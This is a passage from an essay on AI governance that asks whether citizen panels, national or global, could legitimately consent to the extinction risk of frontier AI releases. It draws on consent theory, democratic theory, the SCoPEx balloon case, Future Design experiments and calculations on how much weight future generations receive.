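Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 100 frontier models in the next decade and that each contributes equally to a total risk of 10%. Each release then carries a risk of about one in a thousand. If Hubinger's estimate is a thousand times too high, the risk per release falls to about one in a million, the same as an American's risk of dying on the road over three days. Hardly anyone could reasonably object to that on their own behalf. Yet across 8 billion people, it amounts to 8,000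 expected deaths. The argument from consent is therefore strongest when each person's own risk is high. Someone who worries about very small chances of extinction needs a different argument, based on how many people would die or on the people who would never be born.

### Which kinds of consent a panel could supply

Nobody can ask 8 billion people for permission to impose a risk of extinction, and asking wouldn't help much. If one person in a million refused, going ahead would still expose those 8,000 people to the risk, whereas a patient who refuses an experimental drug doesn't have to take it.

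When people can't consent to a risk, a substitute for their consent may not be enough to justify imposing it. Medical researchers who can't get consent normally have to abandon the experiment. Since 1996, the United States has allowed an exception for emergency research on people who cannot give consent, such as patients in cardiac arrest. Their condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experiment must offer the patients themselves some prospect of benefit. An ethics board must approve the study, and the researchers must consult the community where it will take place. This consultation is one safeguard among several, and the Food and Drug Administration doesn't regard it as consent. A citizen panel on AI might be best understood in the same way.

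Actual consent is a person's own agreement. The members of a panel can give it for themselves and for nobody else.

Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their conduct. John Locke thought that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied that we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. People who use ChatGPT have agreed to some terms of service, but hardly to a chance of human extinction, and people who avoid ChatGPT can't escape that risk by doing so. A panel can't supply other people's tacit consent, because its members' actions don't change anyone else's conduct.

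Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and had thought about it. A panel can provide good evidence of this, since it informs a cross-section of the public and then asks them. Real panels are never quite random samples, but if one were, and 80 of its 100 members accepted a risk, then probably between 72% and 88% of the public would accept it after the same process. If only 55 members accepted it, the range would be 45% to 65%, so the result wouldn't establish that a majority would agree.

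However, evidence that people would agree isn't agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. In his view, no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have agreed on Monday.

Proxy consent is a decision that one person makes for another, as parents do for a young child. A proxy needs authority from the law or from the person concerned, and being chosen by lot doesn't give a panel that authority. A country's legislature or a referendum could, and the panel would then be a proxy for the people of that country, but not for anyone abroad. Without such a mandate, the panel provides evidence about hypothetical consent.

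In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". They want government, academia and civil society to help set the thresholds, as independent bodies do for food and medicines. Their proposal deals with conflicts of interest without a lottery. But patients can refuse a drug that a regulator has approved, whereas people cannot opt out of a catastrophic AI risk. Independent experts can estimate the danger better than lay people can, but someone must still decide whether the public should bear it, and the case for authorisation by the people at risk is strongest for that decision.

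### What refusing costs

A panel that refuses a release also makes a choice for people who never agreed to it. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If an AI model could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 600,000 more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Hubinger and Christiano describe far larger risks, but this case for delay assumes that waiting makes the technology safer.

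Amodei told CNN that if careful developers go too slowly, the wrong people will end up in charge of AI and the risk will rise again. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano, who wants a slowdown, also sees danger in doing without advanced AI systems while other countries and companies use them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die of something. He concludes that people now living could have good reason to accept even a high chance of catastrophe. But even if he is right about the odds, a surgeon still has to ask the patient before a promising operation, and some patients prefer the years they can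 count on. The benefits of AI are a reason for a panel to accept the risk, but they don't entitle a developer to impose it without asking.

They do rule out one easy argument for the panel, that refusing is always the safe course when nobody has consented. Many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which gives refusal some extra weight, but not infinite weight.

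### Consenting to a risk that nobody can measure

Informed consent requires a person to understand the risk. Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity, and experts disagree about whether the risk exists. If valid consent requires a reliable estimate of the probability, no panel can give that consent.

Volunteers in the first human trials of a drug can consent even though nobody knows the chance of serious harm, provided the researchers tell them so. They need to understand what kind of harm is possible, how little anyone knows about its likelihood, and what will happen if something goes wrong. A panel can understand these things about AI. But early drug trials start with small doses in a few people, and the researchers can stop. A panel that approves a model based on a guess about the risk would need similar protection, such as a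 staged release and the power to reverse its decision. Reversal may not be possible for a system that could escape human control.

Anyone else who might decide faces the same difficulty. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that the complexity of AI overwhelms institutions as well as individuals, and counts acceptable existential risk among the questions they have failed to resolve. If citizens can't validly accept a risk because nobody understands it, a company's board can't validly accept it for them, so the objection, if it holds, is an argument for not running the risk.

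### Lafont on blind deference

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has made the best-known case against giving panels the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens who simply accept a panel's verdict defer to it blindly, and that a people can't govern itself that way.

Lafont raises two objections to the claim, often made by supporters of panels, that the public would have reached the same conclusion as the panel because its members are ordinary people. First, the members resemble the public when the panel begins, but by the end they have heard days of evidence that the public hasn't. The better the deliberation works, the less their opinions resemble those of everyone outside. Second, when a panel splits 70 to 30, a citizen can't tell which group shares her values. When she votes for a party or follows a campaign group, she at least picks people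 whose outlook she knows, and she can drop them if they disappoint her.

This objection succeeds against the claim that a panel consents for the public. A panel provides evidence about whether a group would consent, which doesn't show whether any particular individual would.

A defender can still reply that people already defer blindly. The NSA's tests of frontier models are classified. At OpenAI, a committee of the board has the final say on releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Christiano, who has joined that committee, doesn't think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The public had no part in choosing him or in deciding what "acceptable" means. A panel that hears opposing experts in public and publishes its reasons requires less blind trust.

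Lafont welcomes panels when they challenge an official decision or alert the public to something it has neglected, because other citizens then have to make up their own minds. A panel that could only delay a release, or send it to the legislature with reasons, would fit her view fairly well. It would need a weaker mandate than a panel that gives final approval, because it would never accept a risk of death on anyone else's behalf. It would still be responsible for the consequences of delay, though.

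### Lottery or election

The obvious alternative to a citizen panel is the legislature, which voters elect. But by the autumn of 2026, Congress had not decided whether to let companies take this risk. Members had proposed a power to switch off dangerous models, a legal duty of care for developers and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Speaker of the House then sent members home to campaign, although more than 100 Democrats had asked him to cancel the recess so they could work on AI safeguards, according to Common Dreams. Companies may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, but a legislature that knows about a risk and allows it without a vote has not accepted it on its constituents' behalf.

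The philosopher Alexander Guerrero thinks that elections wouldn't serve the public well here even if Congress did vote. "Against Elections" (2014) argues that voters can hold politicians to account only if they know what the politicians are doing and whether it is any good. On technical subjects voters mostly don't know, and well-funded interests influence the politicians instead. Guerrero would replace the general legislature with many single-subject legislatures. A typical one would have about 300 members chosen by lot for three years, with a third replaced each year, and they would hear from experts before deciding. An AI legislature of this kind would have much more time to learn than a panel that meets for a few weekends.

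Landemore reaches a similar conclusion in her book *Politics Without Politicians*, where she declares electoral democracy beyond repair. She argues that elections favour the rich and the overconfident, while a lottery gives ordinary people the same chance of power as anyone else. As evidence that ordinary people deliberate well, she can cite more than 700 panels in over 50 countries by 2023. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of the book in The Nation, objects that her system would disempower everyone who isn't drawn, as well as the politicians.

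The numbers support the reviewer. In a country with 260 million adults, a given person has a one in 2.6 million chance of a seat on a panel of 100. With a new panel every year for 60 years, the chance is still only about one in 43,000, so almost nobody would ever take part in a decision about AI risk. Landemore and Guerrero can answer that a single vote hardly ever changes an election either. But voters can join together to remove a government, which they can't do to a panel that has already disbanded. The political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick have argued that members chosen by lot also have less reason to resist outside pressure, because they never face re-election. An AI company worth a trillion dollars would have a strong incentive to apply such pressure.

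This counts against a panel that claims authority from the lottery alone, but it doesn't favour leaving the decision with the companies. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that Amodei himself is uneasy about private control of a technology that "belongs to all of us". The fifth step holds up better if a legislature creates the panel by statute, defines its task and keeps the power to override it. The panel's authority would then come from voters through the legislature. The lottery would add people who have time to hear the evidence and don't face re-election.

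## Whether one country's panel can accept a risk for the world

The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or roughly 4%. If an American panel approved a model that later killed everyone, about 96% of the victims would be people the panel did not represent.

A national panel's members would also die in an extinction, but they might accept the risk in return for benefits that go mostly to their own country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would save 34,000 American lives and nobody abroad. If an American panel counted only American lives, it could accept any chance of extinction below one in 10,000. If it counted everyone's, the limit would be about one in 240,000. The two limits would be the same if foreigners benefited as much per head as Americans, so a panel's approval imposes less uncompensated risk on other countries when the benefits spread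 more widely.

### Who is owed a say

The all-affected principle is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Its main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people who are subject to the decision. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), calls these the "front-runners" among principles for deciding whom a democracy should include.

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), gave the all-affected principle its most demanding form. He argued that a vote can't go only to the people a decision actually affects, because nobody knows who they are until the vote is over. For example, an AI model might kill everyone if a panel approves its release, but would kill nobody abroad if the panel refuses. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Fung and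 Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that he accepts the implication that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Where this can't be done, he falls back on compensation under international law, which would not help if the model caused human extinction.

Many theorists find this absurd. Robert Dahl, who brought the principle into modern democratic theory, had a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's version is the only coherent one, but that it can't be used to draw boundaries between electorates. This is a serious problem for most laws, but it hardly matters for a risk of human extinction, because that risk affects everyone.

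The all-subjected principle gives a vote to everyone subject to a decision. Andrić (2020) distinguishes a version that counts everyone the decision legally binds from one that counts everyone it coerces. An American panel's approval would neither bind nor coerce a farmer in Malawi, so the farmer has no claim to a vote under either version. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin replies that states now write many laws that bind foreigners abroad, such as those against counterfeiting and terrorism, so this principle would also widen the electorate. American export controls on AI chips support his point, since they bind foreign companies too. But they would give foreigners a say only over the export controls, because the panel's approval binds nobody.

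A supporter of the all-subjected principle can deny foreigners a vote and still think that other rules forbid Americans to kill them. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State. Canada paid for the damage, and in 1941 a tribunal held that no state may permit such serious harm to another's territory. By that rule, an American panel, whoever sat on it, would have no right to approve a release that was likely to cause a catastrophe abroad. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of damage, and there would be no such evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI until it was too late to prevent the harm.

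The two principles therefore disagree most when a panel accepts a risk. Under the all-affected principle, Americans can't accept it for anyone else, while under the all-subjected principle they may decide alone, within whatever limits foreigners' rights impose. A refusal is less contentious. It binds only developers under American law, so the all-subjected principle leaves it to Americans. It does affect foreigners, some of whom might have lived longer with drugs the model would have helped to find, and Goodin would give them a vote on that too. But a refusal leaves them no worse off than they were, so the panel needs less authority from them to make it.

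### What a refusal achieves abroad

A panel's refusal protects nobody if another country releases the same capability. Suppose a model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a foreign developer is 80% likely to release an equally dangerous one soon afterwards. If a second release adds nothing to the danger of the first, an American panel's refusal lowers the world's risk only from 1% to 0.8%, and Americans lose the benefits of going first. An American panel that hears this has a reason to approve the release, and so does a Chinese panel that hears the same about the Americans. The race that Landemore and Tang describe as a stag hunt could therefore continue among citizens as well as companies.

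The problem gets worse as more countries become able to build such models. If ten countries could each release one, and each country's panel had an independent 10% chance of approving, the chance that at least one would approve is 65%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any one group can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. A refusal can still delay such models, though, especially if foreign developers are copying the leader's methods.

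### The balloon test in Sweden

Plans for artificially cooling the planet raise the same dispute about who may approve them. Fung and Gray begin with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire fires sulphur into the stratosphere from Texas. Even if all Americans supported this, countries that got worse storms as a result would want a say.

A much smaller case arose in 2021. Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon that June from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, as part of a project called SCoPEx. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation was to launch it. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight*, this flight would test only the balloon and its gondola, to prepare for a later flight that would release particles into the stratosphere.

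Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. In February the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee demanding that it cancel the flight. Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warns that the technology carries "risks of catastrophic consequences" and objects that a mostly American committee with no Swedish representative was deciding on a flight in Sweden. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard jointly called off the 2021 flight, as Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down* records. C2G's *An interview with Åsa Larsson Blind, Vice-President of the Saami Council* (2022) credits the Council with having "effectively stopped" the experiment in Sweden. Harvard abandoned it altogether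 in 2024.

The equipment test could hardly have hurt anyone. The Council objected to the technology the test might lead to, and to the people approving it. A foreign public could object to an American panel in the same way, even if the model was fairly safe.

But the Council also saw no acceptable reason to allow the experiment in Sweden "or elsewhere", so it claimed to refuse on behalf of the whole world. It had no more authority than Harvard to decide for a Bangladeshi who might want a cooler climate. Harvard needed somewhere to launch its balloon, which gave the Council leverage that most foreign critics of an AI release would lack. An American company can release a model without using anything that a Swede or a Malawian controls.

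### One worldwide panel

If a risk affects everyone, the obvious answer is to draw the panel from the whole world. The closest precedent is the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which civil society groups convened online in 2021 to influence COP26, that year's UN climate conference. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, using surveys, observation and 48 interviews. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her research centre was a founding partner, so the report's criticisms are more credible than its praise.

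An algorithm picked 100 points on the world map, weighted by population. They fell in 49 countries, with 18 points each in China and India and five in the United States. A local organisation near each point looked for four to six candidates. A second lottery drew one person per point from this pool of 675 people, so that the members roughly matched the world's population in sex, age, education and opinions about climate change. About three-quarters of the world's countries had no member, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are both essential to making advanced AI chips.

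Recruitment was often less random than the plan required. Local organisers were supposed to recruit people at least two steps removed from themselves, but some brought in friends, or relatives of acquaintances. Their reasons included the pandemic, street crime and, in authoritarian countries, the difficulty of approaching strangers about a political event. If a panel had power over AI releases, the same shortcuts would make it easy for a government or company to get its own people into the pool.

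Members met for 68 hours over 11 weeks and received $600 each. They spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% needed a translator because the organisers worked in English. One member who understood Hindi noticed that another member's translator was giving his own opinions instead of hers. A woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

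Members learned a lot, but many treated the facilitators as teachers, and most of the experts' testimony was pre-recorded, so members had little chance to challenge it. Before the assembly, 32% of members said climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the small-group discussions. The evidence may have persuaded the doubters, or they may have kept quiet. An organiser of a panel on AI would need to know which of these had happened, because experts disagree about whether the risk from AI is real.

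The assembly had little influence on COP26. Its organisers spoke at five events for accredited delegates and two public ones, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, endorsed the project. But the organisers had no agreed channel to the negotiators. They asked members how humanity could address the crisis fairly and effectively, a question so broad that the members' declaration was broad too. The version presented in Glasgow was an interim draft. Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly affected global climate policy.

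An official convener such as the UN General Assembly could solve some of these problems, but it couldn't make states comply. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. Under the 2021 formula, Americans would hold five of every 100 seats, and Congress is unlikely to let such a panel overrule American developers. So although a worldwide panel has the best claim to speak for the people at risk, it has the least power over the companies that create the risk.

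Another proposed global panel, a citizens' assembly on genome editing, does not appear to have met. The political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed the assembly, with at least 100 members, in *Science* in 2020, two years after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. National panels followed, including an Australian jury in 2021, a British jury in 2022 whose members had experience of genetic conditions, and a Brazilian assembly.

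A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, and took up climate first. In March 2025 Patel and Wilson expected it to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. It now supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign backed by about 30 other organisations, none of them a government or an AI company. In September 2026 the campaign still had only an interim secretariat and was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. It was still calling for global deliberation on AI, which suggests the deliberation expected in early 2026 had not happened on any large scale.

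### National panels with vetoes or weighted votes

Under another design, a treaty would have each government convene its own panel and would bar developers from releasing a frontier model until enough panels had approved it. Each government would comply because the others did, as in an arms control agreement, and evaluators would check their compliance.

Giving every country's panel a veto would block most releases. If 195 panels decided independently and each was 99% likely to approve, the chance of unanimous approval would be 14%. A government could also trade its panel's approval for cheap chips or something unrelated to AI. A treaty between only the United States and China would be much easier to run, and either panel could stop developers in both countries, but it would leave out more than three-quarters of humanity.

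Weighting votes would keep a single country from blocking a release that the others accept. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects that person's interests. Extinction would kill everyone, so a simple way to apply this is to weight each country's panel by population. The European Union requires many of its laws to have the support of 55% of member governments, representing 65% of its population. Under a similar rule for the world, China and India could block a release together because they have about 36% of the world's population, unless the rule also copied the EU's requirement that a blocking minority include at least four governments. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, could do little to approve or block a release by itself. That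 may be fair, but it gives the United States a strong reason not to sign such an agreement.

Both versions also rely on governments to run honest lotteries. A government that wanted a release could handpick the panel's members and evidence, and foreigners would have trouble proving it.

### A national panel that hears or seats foreigners

A single country could act without waiting for a treaty. For example, Congress could create an American panel, require it to hear witnesses from abroad, and make its decision binding on American developers, though other countries would not have to comply.

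Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without a vote, for example if they have a right to speak or if officials must consider how a decision affects outsiders. The Espoo Convention of 1991 works roughly like this for projects that could cause serious environmental harm across borders. Member governments must notify their neighbours and let the public there comment, but the neighbours get no veto. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had not properly met these duties for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station, but construction went ahead. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

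Witnesses could tell an American panel how people in Lagos or Dhaka see a release, but the panel could ignore them. Foreign members would be harder to ignore. If seats were allocated by population, 96 of 100 members would be foreign, and Congress would be very unlikely to agree to that. A few token seats would make little difference. A better arrangement might be two groups, say 100 Americans and 50 people drawn from other countries by a lottery like the Global Assembly's. A release would go ahead only if a majority of each group approved. This would let the foreign members block a risk to their own countries without letting them force a release that Americans had refused.

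Fifty foreign panelists still couldn't consent for eight billion people, but they could provide evidence of what people abroad would accept, which an all-American panel can't. However, Congress could abolish their veto the first time they used it, and foreigners couldn't vote its members out in response. The panel would also have no power over models released in other countries, so its refusals would protect people only while American developers were ahead or other governments refused too.

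## Representing people not yet born

A panel chosen by lot can include people from abroad, but not people who will be born in 2150, and nobody can survey or compensate them either. Yet people not yet born would make up most of those who lose from human extinction. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, expect future generations to outnumber people now alive by thousands or millions to one.

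### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked whether the greater difference is between the first and second or between the second and third. In a world of 8 billion people, the second outcome would mean 7.92 billion deaths, and the third would add only 80 million more. Parfit expected most people to find the first difference greater, but he thought the second was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and their descendants might live on for a very long time.

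If extinction is much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors, a panel should tolerate a far smaller chance of it. A panel that considers extinction only slightly worse would set nearly the same limit for both.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave 1,251 British and 855 American participants a version of the comparison, with the first death toll lowered to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe killing 80% of people, and extinction. A large majority ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and only they were asked which gap was greater. Different groups read different versions. The table gives the share who, like Parfit, found the gap between the 80% catastrophe and extinction greater.

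| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes without comment | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the first row were statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims and neglect the long term unless prompted. Of 28 people whose most important cause was reducing the risk of extinction, 24 agreed with Parfit without a prompt.

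Parfit's supporters can see the reminder as a brief version of what a panel would provide. But it stated outright that extinction would leave "no future for humanity", which nearly gives the answer, and half the British and most of the American participants still disagreed with Parfit. The last version included a promise of a world without war, crime or sadness, which no honest briefing could make. A single paragraph about the future could therefore change a panel's majority view, and the organisers would have to decide whether to include it.

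People can think human extinction very bad without wanting to give up much to prevent it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about 70% of their American and Chinese respondents thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. A short course in expected value, which multiplies the chance of a harm by its size, did not change Americans' priorities. These answers are weak evidence of how much risk people would let a company impose, because someone can think hospitals more urgent than preventing extinction and still refuse a 1% chance of it from a new AI model.

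### Members who speak for later generations

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed a method called Future Design, in which some people play the role of later generations and negotiate with everyone else. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested it on 60 groups of three Japanese students. Each group chose to take either 3,600 or 2,700 yen and divided the money among its members. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group in the chain, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged.

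In 35 of the groups, one member was told to negotiate for the groups that would follow, though this member was still paid from the present group's money. Of these groups, 60% took the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28% of the 25 ordinary groups. The other two members' views shifted too, with 54% of them ending up in favour of the sustainable choice, compared with 28% of the students in ordinary groups.

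This is encouraging, but the experiment was small. Groups could see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Among the groups that went first and saw nothing, five of the seven with a spokesperson made the sustainable choice, compared with one of the five without. That difference is in the same direction, but there were too few groups to prove much. Kamijo and colleagues suspect that Japanese students may have been especially eager to do what professors seemed to want. The spokesperson was also one of only three group members, and a panel of 100 would need 33 spokespeople to match that share.

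Later results are mixed. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people in Taiwan and asked half of them to imagine themselves as a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%. But Kuo and colleagues also describe a study in Bangladesh in which the method worked on rural residents but had little effect on urban ones, and another in which it did not increase willingness to donate to environmental groups.

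Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, has gone furthest in using the method. Residents have planned the town's water supply as if they were living in 2060, and discussed how to pay for replacing pipes on a 70-year cycle. The mayor declared Yahaba a Future Design town in 2018 and set up a Future Strategy Department (Saijo, 2024, *Futurability, Survivability, and the Non‐Steady State in the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma*). Participants in such exercises now usually imagine travelling by time machine to a year such as 2050 at their present age. They describe life then, write the history that led to it, and send advice back to the present.

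The people of Yahaba in 2060 will need water whatever the town decides now, but an AI panel's decision could affect whether anyone is alive in 2060. A panel member who role-plays someone living then has already assumed that humanity survived, and might even thank the earlier panel for taking a risk that paid off. Organisers would have to give the role-players several futures, including one in which a release went well and one in which the panel refused it, and remind them that in another possible future nobody is left to give advice.

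### Guardians, futures assemblies and written reasons

A guardian for future generations is an official who argues for them inside government. A guardian appearing before a citizen panel on AI could call witnesses, cross-examine the developer's experts, or demand a second vote. Such offices have a discouraging record. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not appoint a successor when the first term ended. Hungary created a separate ombudsman in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office four years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, and public bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations. People not yet born can't vote against a government that abolishes their guardian, and any power the guardian has to consent on their behalf comes from a legislature elected by people alive now.

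John and MacAskill propose a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 people. Members would be chosen by lot and serve for about two years, and their only task would be to represent future generations. They would earn roughly what legislators earn, choose their own subjects and summon experts, but their advice would not bind the government. John and MacAskill argue that members would find it easier to look far ahead because they would never face re-election or raise campaign money, and that a government would damage its reputation by ignoring the assembly.

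A futures assembly, like the single-subject legislatures that Guerrero favours, would have time to learn about AI, but its members would still be living people who could benefit from new medicines. John and MacAskill's evidence that the mandate would change members' priorities comes from research on other institutions, since no government had created such an assembly when they wrote. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* recommends youth assemblies whose members would be held accountable later for their decisions. This gives members a reason to avoid leaving debts or pollution, but a much weaker reason to avoid extinction, because nobody would be left to judge them.

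The least demanding reform is a duty to give reasons. John and MacAskill would require a "posterity impact statement" for any proposed law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. They model it on environmental impact assessments, which in many countries require developers to identify the damage a project would do and commit to reducing it. A British bill of 2020 would have made public bodies either publish such an assessment or explain why none was needed, but it never became law. An AI panel could have a similar duty to state whether it counted future people, how much weight it gave them, and what it assumed about their number. The panel could still leave future people out, but others would be able to see that it had.

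### Whether deliberation alone is enough

There is little evidence that discussion alone makes people care more about later generations, so a panel may still need role-players or guardians. In the experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, the ordinary groups also discussed their choice, and 72% of them took the larger sum. The experiment had no groups that decided without talking, so it can't show whether discussion helped. Kamijo and colleagues note that, in earlier research, groups tended to act more selfishly than individuals.

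When officials in Yahaba, Japan, surveyed about 1,000 residents on what they wanted from the waterworks, the answers favoured lower charges. A smaller group toured the purification plants and studied the condition of the pipes over several workshops. None of them played a future resident, yet they recommended adding 200 yen to water charges as a reserve for the future. But the extra charge would have replaced only a few hundred metres of pipe, and the participants themselves would have benefited from safer water. Saijo reports that groups who speak only as themselves tend to plan for the present and mistake today's problems for those of the future.

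Refusing a sizeable risk of extinction also protects people alive today, so an ordinary panel might refuse it without considering later generations. The interests of living and future people are more likely to conflict when the risk is small and the benefits to the living are large.

### How much weight future people get

A spokesperson can remind a panel that future people exist in the calculation, but the panel still has to decide how much they count. Take the earlier example of a model whose release a year sooner would save 600,000 lives, and assume that waiting a year would remove its risk of extinction. If *N* is the number of people alive, *F* the number who would otherwise live in the future, and *w* the weight given to each future life, the highest tolerable chance of extinction is

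*p* = 600,000 / (*N* + *wF*).

Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's estimate, which he calls conservative, of at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. The limits below assume 8 billion people are alive today.

| Weight of one future life | Lives counted | Highest tolerable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 1 in 13,000 |
| One-millionth | 18 billion | 1 in 30,000 |
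| One-thousandth | 10 trillion | 1 in 17 million |
| One-tenth | 1,000 trillion | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 1 | 10,000 trillion | 1 in 17 billion |

Even a weight of one-thousandth lowers the limit more than a thousandfold. Nobody can measure whether a model's risk is one in 17 million or one in 17 billion, so at the higher weights the panel would have to refuse almost any model with a conceivable risk of extinction. Its choice of weight would decide the outcome before it heard any evidence about the model.

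### Why the weight might be lower

Many philosophers deny that merely possible people have any claim to exist. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction wrongs only the 8 billion people it kills, so the lives it prevents should get zero weight. The public seems divided. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether adding a happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Most people think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but agony, which is a difficulty for Narveson's view. If that suffering counts against creating the person, it is hard to explain why happiness never counts in favour.

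Even people who reject Narveson's view face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large decisions change when people meet and have children, and therefore who is born. Suppose a panel approves a model that causes a disaster, and a woman is born a century later into the poorer world that follows. If the panel had refused, her parents would probably never have met. She can't complain that the panel made her worse off, as long as her life is worth living. Parfit concluded that a choice can be wrong even if it makes no particular person worse off, because better-off people could have lived instead. If he is right, a panel member who plays a future resident speaks for whoever comes to live then, not for any particular person.

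Uncertainty is a less philosophical reason to count fewer future lives. John and MacAskill accept that it is rational to discount distant benefits because they are less certain, and distinguish this from impatience. If other dangers carry a constant 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that makes 130 billion future people. Even if each of these lives counts fully, the tolerable chance in the example is then one in 230,000, or one in 35,000 if the other dangers total 1% a year. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this kind of reasoning to argue that people who think extinction likely should put less value on preventing any single cause of it. They can reply that the danger may be temporary, and that if humanity gets through the next century and becomes much safer, the expected number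 of future people is again very large.

Future people would also lose something if the panel refused. Bostrom's figure assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. If a year's delay meant losing the equivalent of one year of that future, the loss would be 10 million lives. Adding this to the 600,000 raises the limit at full weight from one in 17 billion to still only about one in a billion. Future people could lose far more if the refusal were permanent.

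Future people might also gain from a release that protects humanity against another threat. Suppose a model adds a one in 100,000 chance of extinction but helps to make vaccines that remove a two in 100,000 chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic. The release is then worthwhile whatever weight the panel gives future people. If the two figures were swapped, the model would add one in 100,000 overall. A panel that counted only the living would approve it for the 600,000 lives it would save, while one that gave Bostrom's future people even a thousandth of the weight would refuse. At high weights, the lives a model saves this year hardly affect the decision, which depends mostly on whether the release makes extinction more or less likely overall.

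## Acceptable risk expressed in numbers

Developers and officials can apply a panel's risk limit only if it specifies a harm, a probability, a period, and the activity it covers. "The risk must be very low" specifies none of these, so a panel would need to say something like "The chance that one company's models kill more than a million people must stay below 1 in 100,000 a year."

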